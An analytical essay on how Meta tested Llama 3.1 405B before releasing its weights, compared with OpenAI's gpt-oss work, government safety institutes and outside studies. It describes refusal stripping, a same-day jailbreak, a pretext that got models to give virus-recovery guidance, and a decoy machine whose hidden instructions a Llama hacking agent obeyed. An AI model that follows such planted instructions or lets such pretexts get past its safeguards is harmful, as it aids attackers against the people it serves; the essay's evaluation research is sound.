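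The study also had no human participants, so it didn't measure uplift directly. Meta's studies did, but there is no sign that their participants had a model trained further for the task. A better test than either company reported for its open-weight model would compare people given a modified model with people who had only the internet.

Wan and colleagues had already identified further training as a way to get more from the model, and Meta could have tried a simple version of this before making the weights public. It would be unfair to expect Meta to have matched a study published a year later, especially one that relied on OpenAI's in-house training methods.

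### Who reviewed OpenAI's work?

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before it finished the experiments. They saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data and early results from a different model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. Some of these changes made the simulated attacker stronger, such as adding training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures.

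METR did the review under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, although METR removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request.

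METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for its "High" level. The company said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them.

The OpenAI model card reports that every model scored above 63% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI gives 63% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. No model scored above 80%, which is the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. The models therefore look better or worse than experts depending on the comparison, and readers don't know which comparison OpenAI used to make its decision.

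### Can a developer foresee every modification?

Meta could correctly reply that no developer can anticipate everything people will do with a set of weights. OpenAI's study did not try to. Its assumptions about the attacker excluded an example that METR gives, in which a biology company heavily retrains a model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, which other people could misuse.

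A developer can still choose a plausible attacker, state the skills and budget it assumes, and report an estimate of what that attacker might achieve. This leaves some modifications untested, but readers can question the estimate and other researchers can improve it.

Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, an attacker can probably modify that one instead, so the new release adds little danger even if nobody can predict how attackers will modify it.

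OpenAI relied partly on this argument. On most of its biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to the modified gpt-oss. OpenAI had not given those other models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. If so, gpt-oss added even less than the scores suggest.

The argument was less helpful to Meta in July 2024. Llama 3.1 405B was well ahead of Nemotron-4 340B, and attackers could not download a closed model such as GPT-4o and retrain it on their own machines. Meta's comparisons with web search and GPT-4 Turbo were useful for judging the unmodified model, but they did not show whether Llama gave attackers a better starting point for building a more dangerous one.

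Measuring only marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase in danger. Two Chinese open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, and their strong results made gpt-oss look like a smaller step. If every developer compares its model only with the latest release, a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any single release seeming to matter much. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* warns about this and advises developers to consider absolute risk too. To do that, developers need to decide what level of ability would be too dangerous to release, regardless of which models are already available.

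## Which outside experts and governments took part before release?

Meta wrote that outside experts had helped to test Llama 3.1 405B, but it named none of them and reported no test by a government. OpenAI, by contrast, named the outsiders who reviewed its tests of gpt-oss-120b. No law required Meta to involve outside experts or governments. Meta had signed several voluntary commitments on testing, but these promised less than many people thought.

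### The experts Meta mentioned

Outside experts had their clearest role in the study of chemical and biological weapons. Specialists in these weapons helped Meta design the study, scored the teams' plans and reviewed the results. Meta's safety post said "external experts" helped, but not how many of the specialists were external. Meta presented the conclusion that the risk was low as its own. The experts may have agreed, or they may only have confirmed that the scores were sound.

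Outside specialists also took part in the red teaming. They helped Meta map the most serious risks and helped with more focused attacks on the model. Meta doesn't say how many specialists took part, how long they worked or whether they could use a version without refusal training.

It is unclear whether outsiders took part in the child safety work. Meta wrote that it worked "alongside a team of experts" and "partnered with content specialists". Meta uses the same word, "partnered", elsewhere for work with specialists on its own staff, so it does not establish that these specialists were outsiders.

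Meta reports no outside testers for its hacking tests. All 62 participants in the human study were Meta employees, and Hack The Box only supplied the practice machines. Other companies provided most of the human-written examples for Meta's safety training, but this was part of building the model, not testing it.

Meta (2023) had been more specific about Llama 2 in a submission to the British government's AI summit. It said that employees, contract workers and outside vendors had all red-teamed the model. It also described an event at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 people attacked Llama 2 and models from other companies. The convention took place in August 2023, the month after Meta published the Llama 2 weights, so the findings could improve later models but not that release. Meta reported no comparable event for Llama 3.1 405B, before or after its release.

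### Work on standards

Meta names nine organisations in its safety post but doesn't say that any of them tested the model.

MLCommons and NIST, the American government's standards agency, worked with Meta on common definitions, threat models and evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, worked with Meta on definitions and good practice. Thorn and All Tech Is Human had published the child-safety principles that Meta adopted. Amazon's cloud business AWS, Nvidia and Databricks helped distribute Meta's safety tools along with the model.

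MLCommons's list of harms influenced which topics Meta's benchmarks covered. But Meta collected the prompts and ran the tests itself, and the list isn't evidence of how a particular model behaves.

NIST is the most interesting name on the list because it housed the American AI Safety Institute. Meta wrote only that it "supports new safety institutes" and works with NIST on standards. The company did not say that the institute had tested the 405B model, though the post would have been an obvious place to mention it.

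### Who controlled each test?

An outside expert can bring knowledge that a company lacks and still be unable to challenge the company. Someone who scores plans for Meta can do little about a badly designed study and may have signed a contract that forbids discussing it. To judge how independent a test was, it helps to know who designed it, who paid for it, what access outsiders had to the model, who could publish the results, and who decided whether to release the model.

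Meta made the release decision in every case. It doesn't say who paid for the tests, but presumably Meta paid for them itself. The table covers the other three questions.

| Test | Who designed it? | What access did outsiders have? | Who could publish the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hacking study | Meta | No outside testers reported | Meta |
| Automated cyberattack tests | Meta | None reported before release; public code afterwards | Meta at first; later, anyone who reran the tests |
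| Chemical and biological study | Meta and specialists, some of them external | They saw plans and results; access to the model unknown | Meta published a summary; the experts' rights are unknown |
| Red teaming | Meta, with outside help on risk categories | Some outsiders helped to attack the model; terms unknown | Unknown for outsiders |
| Safety benchmarks | Meta, using MLCommons categories | None reported | Meta |
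| Child-safety testing | Meta; the role of outsiders is unknown | Unknown | Unknown for outsiders |

Meta reported the most outside help with the weapons study, but it published so little about that study that readers gain almost nothing from the experts' involvement. Meta reported no outside testers for the hacking study, but it published enough detail for anyone to find the study's weaknesses, which allowed more outside scrutiny than the experts' involvement in the weapons study did.

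The unknown entries affect how much readers can infer from the weapons experts' silence. That silence is mildly reassuring if the experts were free to object in public, but it isn't evidence either way if a contract stops them from speaking. METR, by contrast, disclosed its nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI, so readers can take it into account.

The terms of an outside review probably matter more than who paid for it. A company can pay reviewers and still guarantee their right to publish, and unpaid reviewers may hold back criticism because they want access to the next model.

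### What Meta had promised governments

In July 2023, Meta and six other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to have internal and external testers red-team their new models, with attention to biological and cyber risks. Meta's use of unnamed experts seems to satisfy this promise, which did not require companies to name their testers or let a government take part.

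In its 2023 submission, Meta quoted another of the commitments, to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. The commitment set no deadline and did not specify what a company had to share. Meta cited the research paper, user guide and licence it had published with Llama 2 as evidence that it was keeping the commitment. By that generous standard, the papers it published with Llama 3.1 405B would count too.

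The companies also promised to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Meta said it would treat the unreleased weights of frontier models as core intellectual property and limit access to staff who needed it. The promise was meant to prevent theft and did not stop Meta from publishing the weights whenever it chose.

The promises about particular models may not have covered Llama 3.1 405B. They applied to models more powerful than the best available, and the text gave GPT-4 as an example of the best. The 405B model was about as capable as GPT-4o, which was newer and stronger than GPT-4, so it was covered if the comparison was with the models of July 2023. If the standard was meant to rise as better models came out, Meta could argue that its model only matched the best available and so wasn't covered.

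TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that in May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree to give his government access to new models before release. Meta's chief executive was not among them. When Sunak announced the deal that June, he spoke of "early or priority access", and his officials were still trying to work out what this meant.

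In November 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and developers, including Meta, agreed to cooperate on testing new models. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the same time. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* named Google DeepMind among the partners that had agreed to work with the institute. The summit's text on testing did not explicitly commit any named company to submitting its future models to AISI, which made it hard to say later whether a company had broken its word.

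Meta was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, published that November, describes these as commitments to identify, assess and manage AI risks. The companies promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators or their "home governments" (the US government, in Meta's case).

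The signatories also agreed to explain publicly how outsiders were involved in assessing their models, if at all. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish safety frameworks. When Meta released the 405B model two months after the Seoul summit, it had assessed the risks and could decide for itself whether a government test was appropriate.

The promises made to the White House, at Bletchley and in Seoul were not legally binding. On the public evidence, Meta did not clearly break any of them by releasing the model without a government test.

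### Why no reporting law applied

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red teaming. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 38% of the threshold.

Even a company above the order's threshold only had to report its own test results. It did not have to let officials test the model or wait for permission to release it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

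The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and training the 405B model took almost four times that many. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any serious risks. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from these duties. But the Act came into force on 1 August 2024, nine days after Meta's release, and the duties began a year later. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

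Both laws used training computation as a rough measure of how capable a model might be, and neither threshold changes if the developer publishes the weights.

### Did the British institute get access?

In April 2024, three months before the release, Politico reported that Meta and OpenAI were about to launch new models and had not let the UK AI Safety Institute test them first. It cited four unnamed people close to the matter. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that AI companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that "our principal relationship is with the U.S. AI Safety Institute".

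One participant in an online discussion wrote that people at AISI, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called the article very wrong and said that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release. AISI wrote that spring that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies" on such tests. It did not name the companies.

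These objections are weak evidence about Meta, because if a second company was sharing its models, it could easily have been Anthropic or OpenAI. The private comments are also second-hand, whereas Clegg spoke on the record. His explanation makes most sense if Meta was not planning to give the British institute early access, but he did not say that Meta had refused, and the company could have changed its plans by July.

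Later accounts of the UK AI Safety Institute's (AISI) work don't mention an early test of a Meta model. By November 2024, the institute had tested 16 models. It named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "among the companies" that had worked with it. Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that AISI wanted to work with more companies and expected promised legislation to make this easier. TIME found that the institute had tested at least three frontier models before their launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

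Llama 3.1 405B could still have been one of the 16, since the institute also tests models that are already public. The institute may also have tested it before release without the test being reported. But OpenAI and Anthropic said in their launch documents that the British institute had tested o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Meta had good reason to disclose such a test too, especially in a post meant to reassure people about safety.

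Meta's silence, Clegg's remark and the later accounts together make it likely that the British institute did not test the 405B model before release. They don't prove it, because a company may not disclose a real test. The Gemini Ultra test went unreported until TIME learned of it from three people with knowledge of the matter. There is less evidence about the American institute. Meta didn't mention a test by it in the release documents either, and it is unclear from Clegg's remark what the relationship involved.

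### Could a government have tested the model in time?

Anthropic had already shown that a government institute could test a model before release. When it launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, five weeks before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, it announced that the British institute had tested the model and shared the results with its American counterpart.

The British and American institutes had signed a cooperation agreement in April 2024, and one round of testing could serve both. This weakens Clegg's objection about many jurisdictions. It would still be wasteful for every government to repeat the same tests, and a company could reasonably refuse to go through them all. According to TIME, the British institute had £100 million, around ten times the American institute's budget.

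Working out the terms of access had taken some time. British officials first asked the companies for their models' weights. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and sharing them might lead other governments to demand the same. The officials dropped the request once they realised they could do most of their tests through a chat window.

They also worried that a company might watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. TIME describes a compromise in which the companies kept no logs of the institute's tests and did not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers kept classified information off the companies' computers. For example, they could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that can plan detailed experiments with the harmless virus can also plan them with the dangerous one.

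Most of these difficulties would have been smaller with Llama 3.1 405B. Meta was about to release the weights publicly, so it had much less to lose by sharing them with a government a few weeks early. The institute could then have run the model on its own machines, where Meta couldn't see the tests, and perhaps asked it classified questions directly. Meta could also have supplied the helpful-only version that it used in its phishing test.

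The institute could have made only limited use of the weights, because even in January 2025, according to TIME, it lacked the infrastructure and expertise to examine the inside of a frontier model for dangers. But its usual methods would have been enough to check Meta's results independently. The institute says these methods included automated question sets, red teaming by experts on particular threats, and human uplift studies similar to randomised trials. A full uplift study might have taken too long, but the institute could have run its question sets much faster.

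A test that found no problems would not have proved the model safe. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to rule out all risks with confidence. AISI says its tests do not certify that a model is safe. It also keeps some results secret because they contain sensitive material, so the public might have learned only that a test had taken place.

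The institute was not completely independent either, because it depended on the companies' goodwill. Irving said this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime", and TIME noted that the British government had economic reasons not to antagonise large technology companies. Still, the institute had no product to launch, and it could have warned Meta about a problem in time for Meta to hold back the weights.

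### Agreements since the release

When Clegg called the American institute Meta's principal relationship in April 2024, the institute had not announced a testing agreement with any developer. It signed its first agreements to test models before deployment in August, the month after Meta's release, with OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta.

The two institutes soon began testing models together. AISI lists joint pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of o1, which it announced in November and December 2024. According to TIME, the institutes found that testers could "routinely" get around Claude's safeguards. They also found Claude better than any other model they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research. Such findings about Llama 3.1 405B would have been useful before its weights became public, but outsiders had to look for these problems after the release.

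The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and continued this work. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had tested its models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities for more than a year, and had also looked for security flaws in the company's agents. CAISI signed agreements with more developers in May 2026. That month, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering rules, somewhat similar to the British approach, for vetting models. Sunak told the newspaper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

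The British government does not say whether Meta now gives it early access to models. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. The minister, Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it can access, because the information is commercially sensitive and affects security. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, external experts join the company's work on identifying threats "where appropriate", which leaves Meta considerable discretion over outside help.

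## What did outsiders find when they tested the released model?

The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B together. But they started in October 2024, more than two months after the model became available to download, and they weren't looking for dangers. The tests more relevant to attackers came from a Cambridge master's student, who used the model as an automated hacker, and from a RAND paper on biological weapons.

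### The three institutes' joint exercise

The institutes wanted to try joint testing before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco that November. Because the model's weights were open, they did not have to negotiate access with a developer. According to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they used three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), reading questions that sometimes have no answer in the text (SQuAD 2.0), and a knowledge test in fourteen languages (MMMLU).

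For the mathematics test, every team gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Their scores still differed by several points, so the teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. The differences came from the software that picked the final answer out of the model's text, and from limits on how much the model could write. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. The American team had 96.4% and the British team 94.8%, close to the 96.8% that Meta published.

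The model got about 10% of the problems wrong on Singapore's first count but less than 4% on the corrected count, so most of its apparent mistakes came from a fault in the test. In a test of dangerous abilities, a fault like this would make a model look safer than it is. The institutes noticed the fault because several teams had run the same test on the same model. Meta does not report that a second team ran its automated hacking test, where a similar fault would have been much harder to spot.

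The reading test produced a larger gap, and this one was not caused by a bug. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine two kinds of accuracy. The British team got 73.3 and the Singapore team got 77.5, both with basic instructions. The American team got 82.7 after letting the model reason first and spending extra time improving the instructions. All three teams tested the same weights, and the difference of more than nine points came entirely from how they used them.

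Only the American team ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes described the exercise as a study of method and acknowledged that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to separate leading models. The exercise included no questions about hacking or weapons and did not measure refusals, so it is not evidence that three governments found the model safe.

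### A hacking agent built on the model

*Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024), a master's thesis submitted three weeks after the release, tested the 405B model's hacking ability more fairly than Meta had. In Meta's test, the model had to write each command in full and wait for the result. Many hacking programs stall under those conditions because they prompt the user for one piece of information after another. Heckel kept a connection open so that the model could use such programs normally, and let it pause while a slow command finished.

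The targets were nine easy practice machines from Hack The Box, the service Meta had used for its human study. Each model attacked each machine three times. The table shows totals from the published results, and its middle column excludes two machines that Heckel had used to improve the agent.

| Model | Broke in (27 runs) | Broke in, without the two development machines (21 runs) | Read a file reserved for administrators (27 runs) |
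|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 11 | 11 |

Every attempt by the 405B model to exploit a vulnerability failed in Meta's own test, but in Heckel's test it broke in eight times with no human help. Some of the difference must come from the targets, because Heckel picked machines with well-known flaws that standard tools can exploit and avoided any that required web pages or slow password cracking. The machines also have published solutions, which the models may have seen in training. Still, the result shows that the model's failures in Meta's test were not a reliable guide to what it could do.

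Heckel concludes that the newest downloadable models are "on par" with a leading proprietary one. That is roughly true of Mistral Large 2 but not of Llama, which broke in about half as often as GPT-4o and did no better on any of the nine machines. Heckel also cautions that the results alone do not prove a significant cyber threat.

The thesis helps answer whether refusals could explain the model's poor results, which Meta's paper left open. Heckel rented the ordinary safety-tuned version from a commercial host and told it that it was an expert in cyber operations, and it never refused. The host also sent no warning about suspicious activity, though cloud companies could in principle monitor for it.

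Heckel used a decoy machine to attack an automated attacker running on Llama. The decoy's replies contained hidden instructions, and the Llama agent obeyed a direct command from it in all three trials, even after a warning that this might happen. A fake attack program fooled the Llama agent less easily than it fooled GPT-4o, because the Llama agent tended to read the program first and then ran out of steps.

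Two other early findings are limited evidence about the 405B model because they come from smaller Llama 3 models. Heckel also tried two 8-billion-parameter models, one with its refusals removed and one with extra training in security, and neither managed a meaningful attack. Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade said that his team could strip the refusals from Llama 3 70B in minutes for 50 cents. He expected the 405B model to be cheap to alter too, but had not yet tried. thezvi reported that a well-known jailbreaker got around the 405B model's refusals on the day of release without altering the model, and called it "a piece of cake".

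### A direct challenge on biological weapons

Meta judged that releasing its models carried a low risk of helping with a biological attack. Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, after questioning Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They posted a first version of the paper in June 2025, and RAND published the final one that December.

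Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessors are wrong to be reassured by the need for tacit knowledge. By definition, a practical skill stops being tacit once someone has put it into words. They think the supposed barrier can be broken down into separate capabilities, such as acquiring materials and carrying out particular procedures, which a language model can explain in words. Someone who read those explanations would then need much less of the training that assessors treat as essential.

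Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for a bomb attack in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and learned mostly from the internet. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, a University of Virginia post (2026) sympathetic to their argument, his notes describe how he chose between methods and repeatedly solved unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey claim that this work was more complex than the laboratory procedures for handling animal viruses.

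They then talked with the models about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, a task they consider relevant to other viruses too. They report that all three models gave accurate instructions and guidance. They could also get a model to help by telling a plausible story about legitimate research, which suggests that refusals offer little protection against someone who asks carefully. RAND concludes in its summary that models can already guide "motivated users to develop biological weapons".

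That conclusion contradicts Meta's view of the risk but not its measurements. Meta compared teams that had a model with teams that had only the internet, whereas Brent and McKelvey asked whether the models' answers were correct. If a model gets nine steps out of ten right, and a patient person with a search engine also finds nine, the model's answers are accurate but the uplift is zero. RAND (2024) had made this point about its earlier planning experiment, where the models' worrying answers generally matched what was already on the internet.

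Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group, and they judged the answers themselves. Nobody with less knowledge tried to get the same help or tried the instructions in a laboratory. A person who can tell that an answer is accurate already knows a good deal about the subject, and will probably ask better questions than a beginner. The dialogues are good evidence that a knowledgeable user can get the information out of the model, but much weaker evidence about what a novice would achieve.

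The Norwegian case has a similar problem. The bomber succeeded using only the internet, years before language models were of any use for such work, so his case suggests that a determined amateur needs neither an apprenticeship nor a model. It is also a single success, and people who tried something similar and gave up are unlikely to have left such detailed notes.

However, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, sees a "stark qualitative difference" between getting all the information together and searching for the pieces, probably without success. Meta's study was meant to measure this difference, but Meta didn't publish its scores, so readers can't compare them with Brent and McKelvey's claim.

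### Is hands-on skill really a barrier?

Two writers argue against Brent and McKelvey's view, though neither names them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, objects to defining tacit knowledge as tips that someone could write down, because some of it is unconscious, so the person who has it couldn't describe it, and some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up.

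Her best example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A factory in Kazakhstan received detailed instructions and samples from the Russian institute that had designed the weapon, and its staff still took five years to produce it. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work with them, and then needed three more years to adapt the process to local conditions. This is strong evidence that written instructions can be insufficient even for professionals. But the factory had to produce a weapon for an army, and a small group trying to make a small amount might face fewer of these problems.

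Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes obstacles at a much smaller scale. Students may need more than 50 attempts to transfer a liquid correctly, and a beginner may not realise for weeks that a culture is contaminated. One reader who had worked with DNA called this exaggerated and said that basic coordination and first-year chemistry are enough for most of the work.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is relevant to this dispute because its core tasks were similar to the one in Brent and McKelvey's dialogues. Few novices completed them, with or without help from models newer than Llama 3.1 405B, so accurate guidance did not make many beginners competent at virology in eight weeks. One result partly supports Brent and McKelvey. Among participants who stayed for the whole trial, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, a hands-on skill, compared with 63% of those without.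 The difference was statistically significant, but leaving out the people who quit makes this comparison less reliable than one that includes all participants.

Some evidence also suggests that models can put practical know-how into words. Transformer reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on a SecureBio test of laboratory troubleshooting in 2025. But o3 was much stronger than Llama 3.1 405B, and the test involved no laboratory work.

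Other reviews don't settle the matter. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that public language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and carrying out an attack, compared with internet access. The evidence for such claims was thin. Walsh (2024) had warned that RAND and OpenAI may have overstated their early results, because RAND had tested planning, OpenAI had tested access to information, and neither had tested whether people could make anything. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the real-world effect of AI on biological weapons unclear, partly because governments keep key evidence secret and some experiments are prohibited.

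On balance, Brent and McKelvey give good reason to doubt that Llama's answers were harmless, but not to conclude that releasing the model made an attack much more likely. The two closed models gave similar help and were already available to anyone with an account. Unlike with those models, though, nobody could monitor how people used Llama or withdraw it after its release.

### What can the absence of a disaster show?

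When Meta released the model, Ladish said that most real attacks he had seen involving language models had used GPT-4, because attackers almost always want the best model. He thought Llama 3.1 405B might be the first open-weight model they would prefer, since they could retrain it for anything. thezvi expected people to use Llama models for spam and phishing, but doubted many would pay to run the largest one for a small gain in quality.

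The publication Transformer wrote in early 2026, about eighteen months after the release, that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened. This is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, because if the model had made such attacks easy and many people had wanted to commit one, somebody would probably have done so by then.

Eighteen months without a disaster is poor evidence against a smaller or rarer danger. Suppose a biological disaster normally happens once a century, and the model may have made it ten times as likely. If it did, there would still be an 86% chance of eighteen months without one, compared with 98.5% at the normal rate. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would, after those eighteen months, still give the tenfold increase a 47% chance.

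Few people want to carry out such attacks. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, too few to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related sciences every year, and hardly any of those graduates attack anyone. A model could therefore give many people a dangerous skill without any attack following.

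Cyberattacks are common enough that an effect from Llama could be visible in attack statistics, but it would be hard to trace that effect to the model. Victims can see what an intruder did but can't tell which model gave the advice, and Meta has no record of what people do when they run the weights privately. Attackers have also had better open-weight models to choose from since 2024, so the absence of attacks traced to Llama 3.1 405B becomes weaker evidence about its risks each year.

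### Was Meta right for the wrong reasons?

In the week of the release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it more than 99% likely that the model was safe enough for all practical purposes. He also thought that Meta's tests had not shown this and would probably have missed a danger if there had been one. His view has held up well.

He was confident because people had been using other models of GPT-4's level for more than a year, but he had doubts because of how Meta had tested. He wanted testers to have a version without safety training, extra tools, and the chance to train the model further, since attackers would have all of these. He would give Meta's finding of "insignificant uplift" only partial weight, and only if the participants had used such a version. Meta has never said whether the teams in its weapons tests had one.

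Mowshowitz addressed two easily confused questions, whether Meta's conclusion was right and whether its tests justified that conclusion. Later evidence mostly concerns the first question and is fairly favorable to Meta. Novices using stronger models than Llama gained little in the laboratory. In the separate hacking trial that RAND ran for Britain's AI Security Institute with 2025 models, most differences in completion rates were not statistically significant. But a 2026 trial of other models can't make up for flaws in Meta's 2024 study. Heckel's thesis and the institutes' exercise concern the methods, and show how easily a tester can underestimate a model through the choice of tools, instructions or scoring software.

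One weakness in Mowshowitz's reasoning is that the reassuring experience with GPT-4 came from a model that OpenAI could monitor. Ladish pointed out that OpenAI could shut down a customer's harmful version of GPT-4o, while Meta could do nothing about a harmful version of Llama. Mowshowitz accepted that risk for a model at this level of capability. He was more worried that Meta would keep releasing stronger models until one was dangerous, and that tests like these would not identify it before its weights were public.

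## How did the testing compare with other developers' practice, and did Meta change its own?

Some weaknesses of Meta's 2024 tests were common across the industry, and others were specific to Meta. The fairest comparison is with models released within the same few months. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card, a report on the model's risks, on 8 August. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June with a short addendum to an earlier model card. Neither company released its model's weights. A week after Anthropic's release, Google published the weights of Gemma 2 along with a technical report. Gemma 2 is the closest match because its weights were public, like Llama's, but its largest version had only 27 billion parameters and was much weaker than Llama 3.1 405B.

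| | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities tested | Hacking, phishing, chemical and biological weapons | Hacking, biological threats, persuasion, autonomy | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, autonomy | Hacking, weapons knowledge, persuasion, self-copying |
| Outside evaluators named | None | METR, Apollo Research | British AI Safety Institute | None |
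| Results published | Figures for hacking, none for weapons | Figures in most areas | Mostly conclusions | Figures for hacking, a verdict of "low" for weapons knowledge |
| Rule for release | None | "Medium" risk or lower after safeguards | Below the thresholds for stricter safeguards | None yet in force |

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 19% of high-school hacking puzzles, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. Google reported that Gemma 2 solved 34 of 76 puzzles in a public beginners' set and none of 13 challenges based on Hack The Box.

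Meta did more on hacking than the other three developers. Only Meta reported an experiment in which people attacked computers with and without the model. It published its p-values, its doubts and much of its test code on the day it released the model, whereas OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card 12 weeks after people began using it.

Meta did less outside testing than OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI used more than 100 outside red teamers and named two organisations that had assessed its model, and Anthropic gave the British institute access before release. Meta also reported no test of whether its model could copy itself or pursue long tasks without supervision, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all examined these abilities in some form. Anthropic and Google published hardly more figures on weapons risks than Meta did. But Anthropic, unlike Meta, could have withdrawn its model after release,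 and the model Google published was much less capable than the best available.

### The missing decision rule

Meta also had no published rule connecting its test results to its decision to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) explains that developers use thresholds in such rules to decide when a model needs more tests or safeguards, and when to pause or restrict it. Most of the company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* now contain such thresholds.

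By July 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies that tied safeguards or release to how risky a model was. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 called for stricter safeguards if a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 sorted models into four risk levels and allowed release only at the lower two. Google had published a framework in May 2024 but did not plan to have it fully working until early 2025.

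These thresholds were imprecise. OpenAI's definition of high biological risk referred to "meaningfully improved assistance", which is about as vague as Meta's "meaningful uplift". But OpenAI also specified who would get the assistance (people with basic training in a relevant field), what they could do with it, and what the company would do if a model reached that level. For weapons, Meta said in its safety post that it was concerned with attackers of low and moderate skill and was comparing the model with the internet. It did not say how large an improvement would count as meaningful, or what it would do if it found one.

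The hacking study can show why it matters to fix a threshold in advance. The share of phases that the 31 novices completed was 5 to 6 percentage points higher in the hour with the model than in the hour without it, with a rough 95% interval from 6 points lower to 17 points higher. The table applies three hypothetical rules to that result.

| Rule set before the study | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Release unless the difference is statistically significant | Release |
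| Release if the study rules out a gain of 20 points | Release |
| Release if the study rules out a gain of 10 points | Not yet, because the gain could be as high as 17 |

The same data can lead to different decisions under different rules, so a company that chooses its rule after seeing the data can choose one that permits the release, perhaps without noticing. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but readers cannot check.

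The first rule also perversely makes a model more likely to pass if the study is smaller, because a smaller study is less likely to find a significant difference. The third rule instead gives the company a reason to recruit more people. On the same rough assumptions, Meta would have needed about 80 novices for an 80% chance of passing under that rule if the model really made no difference.

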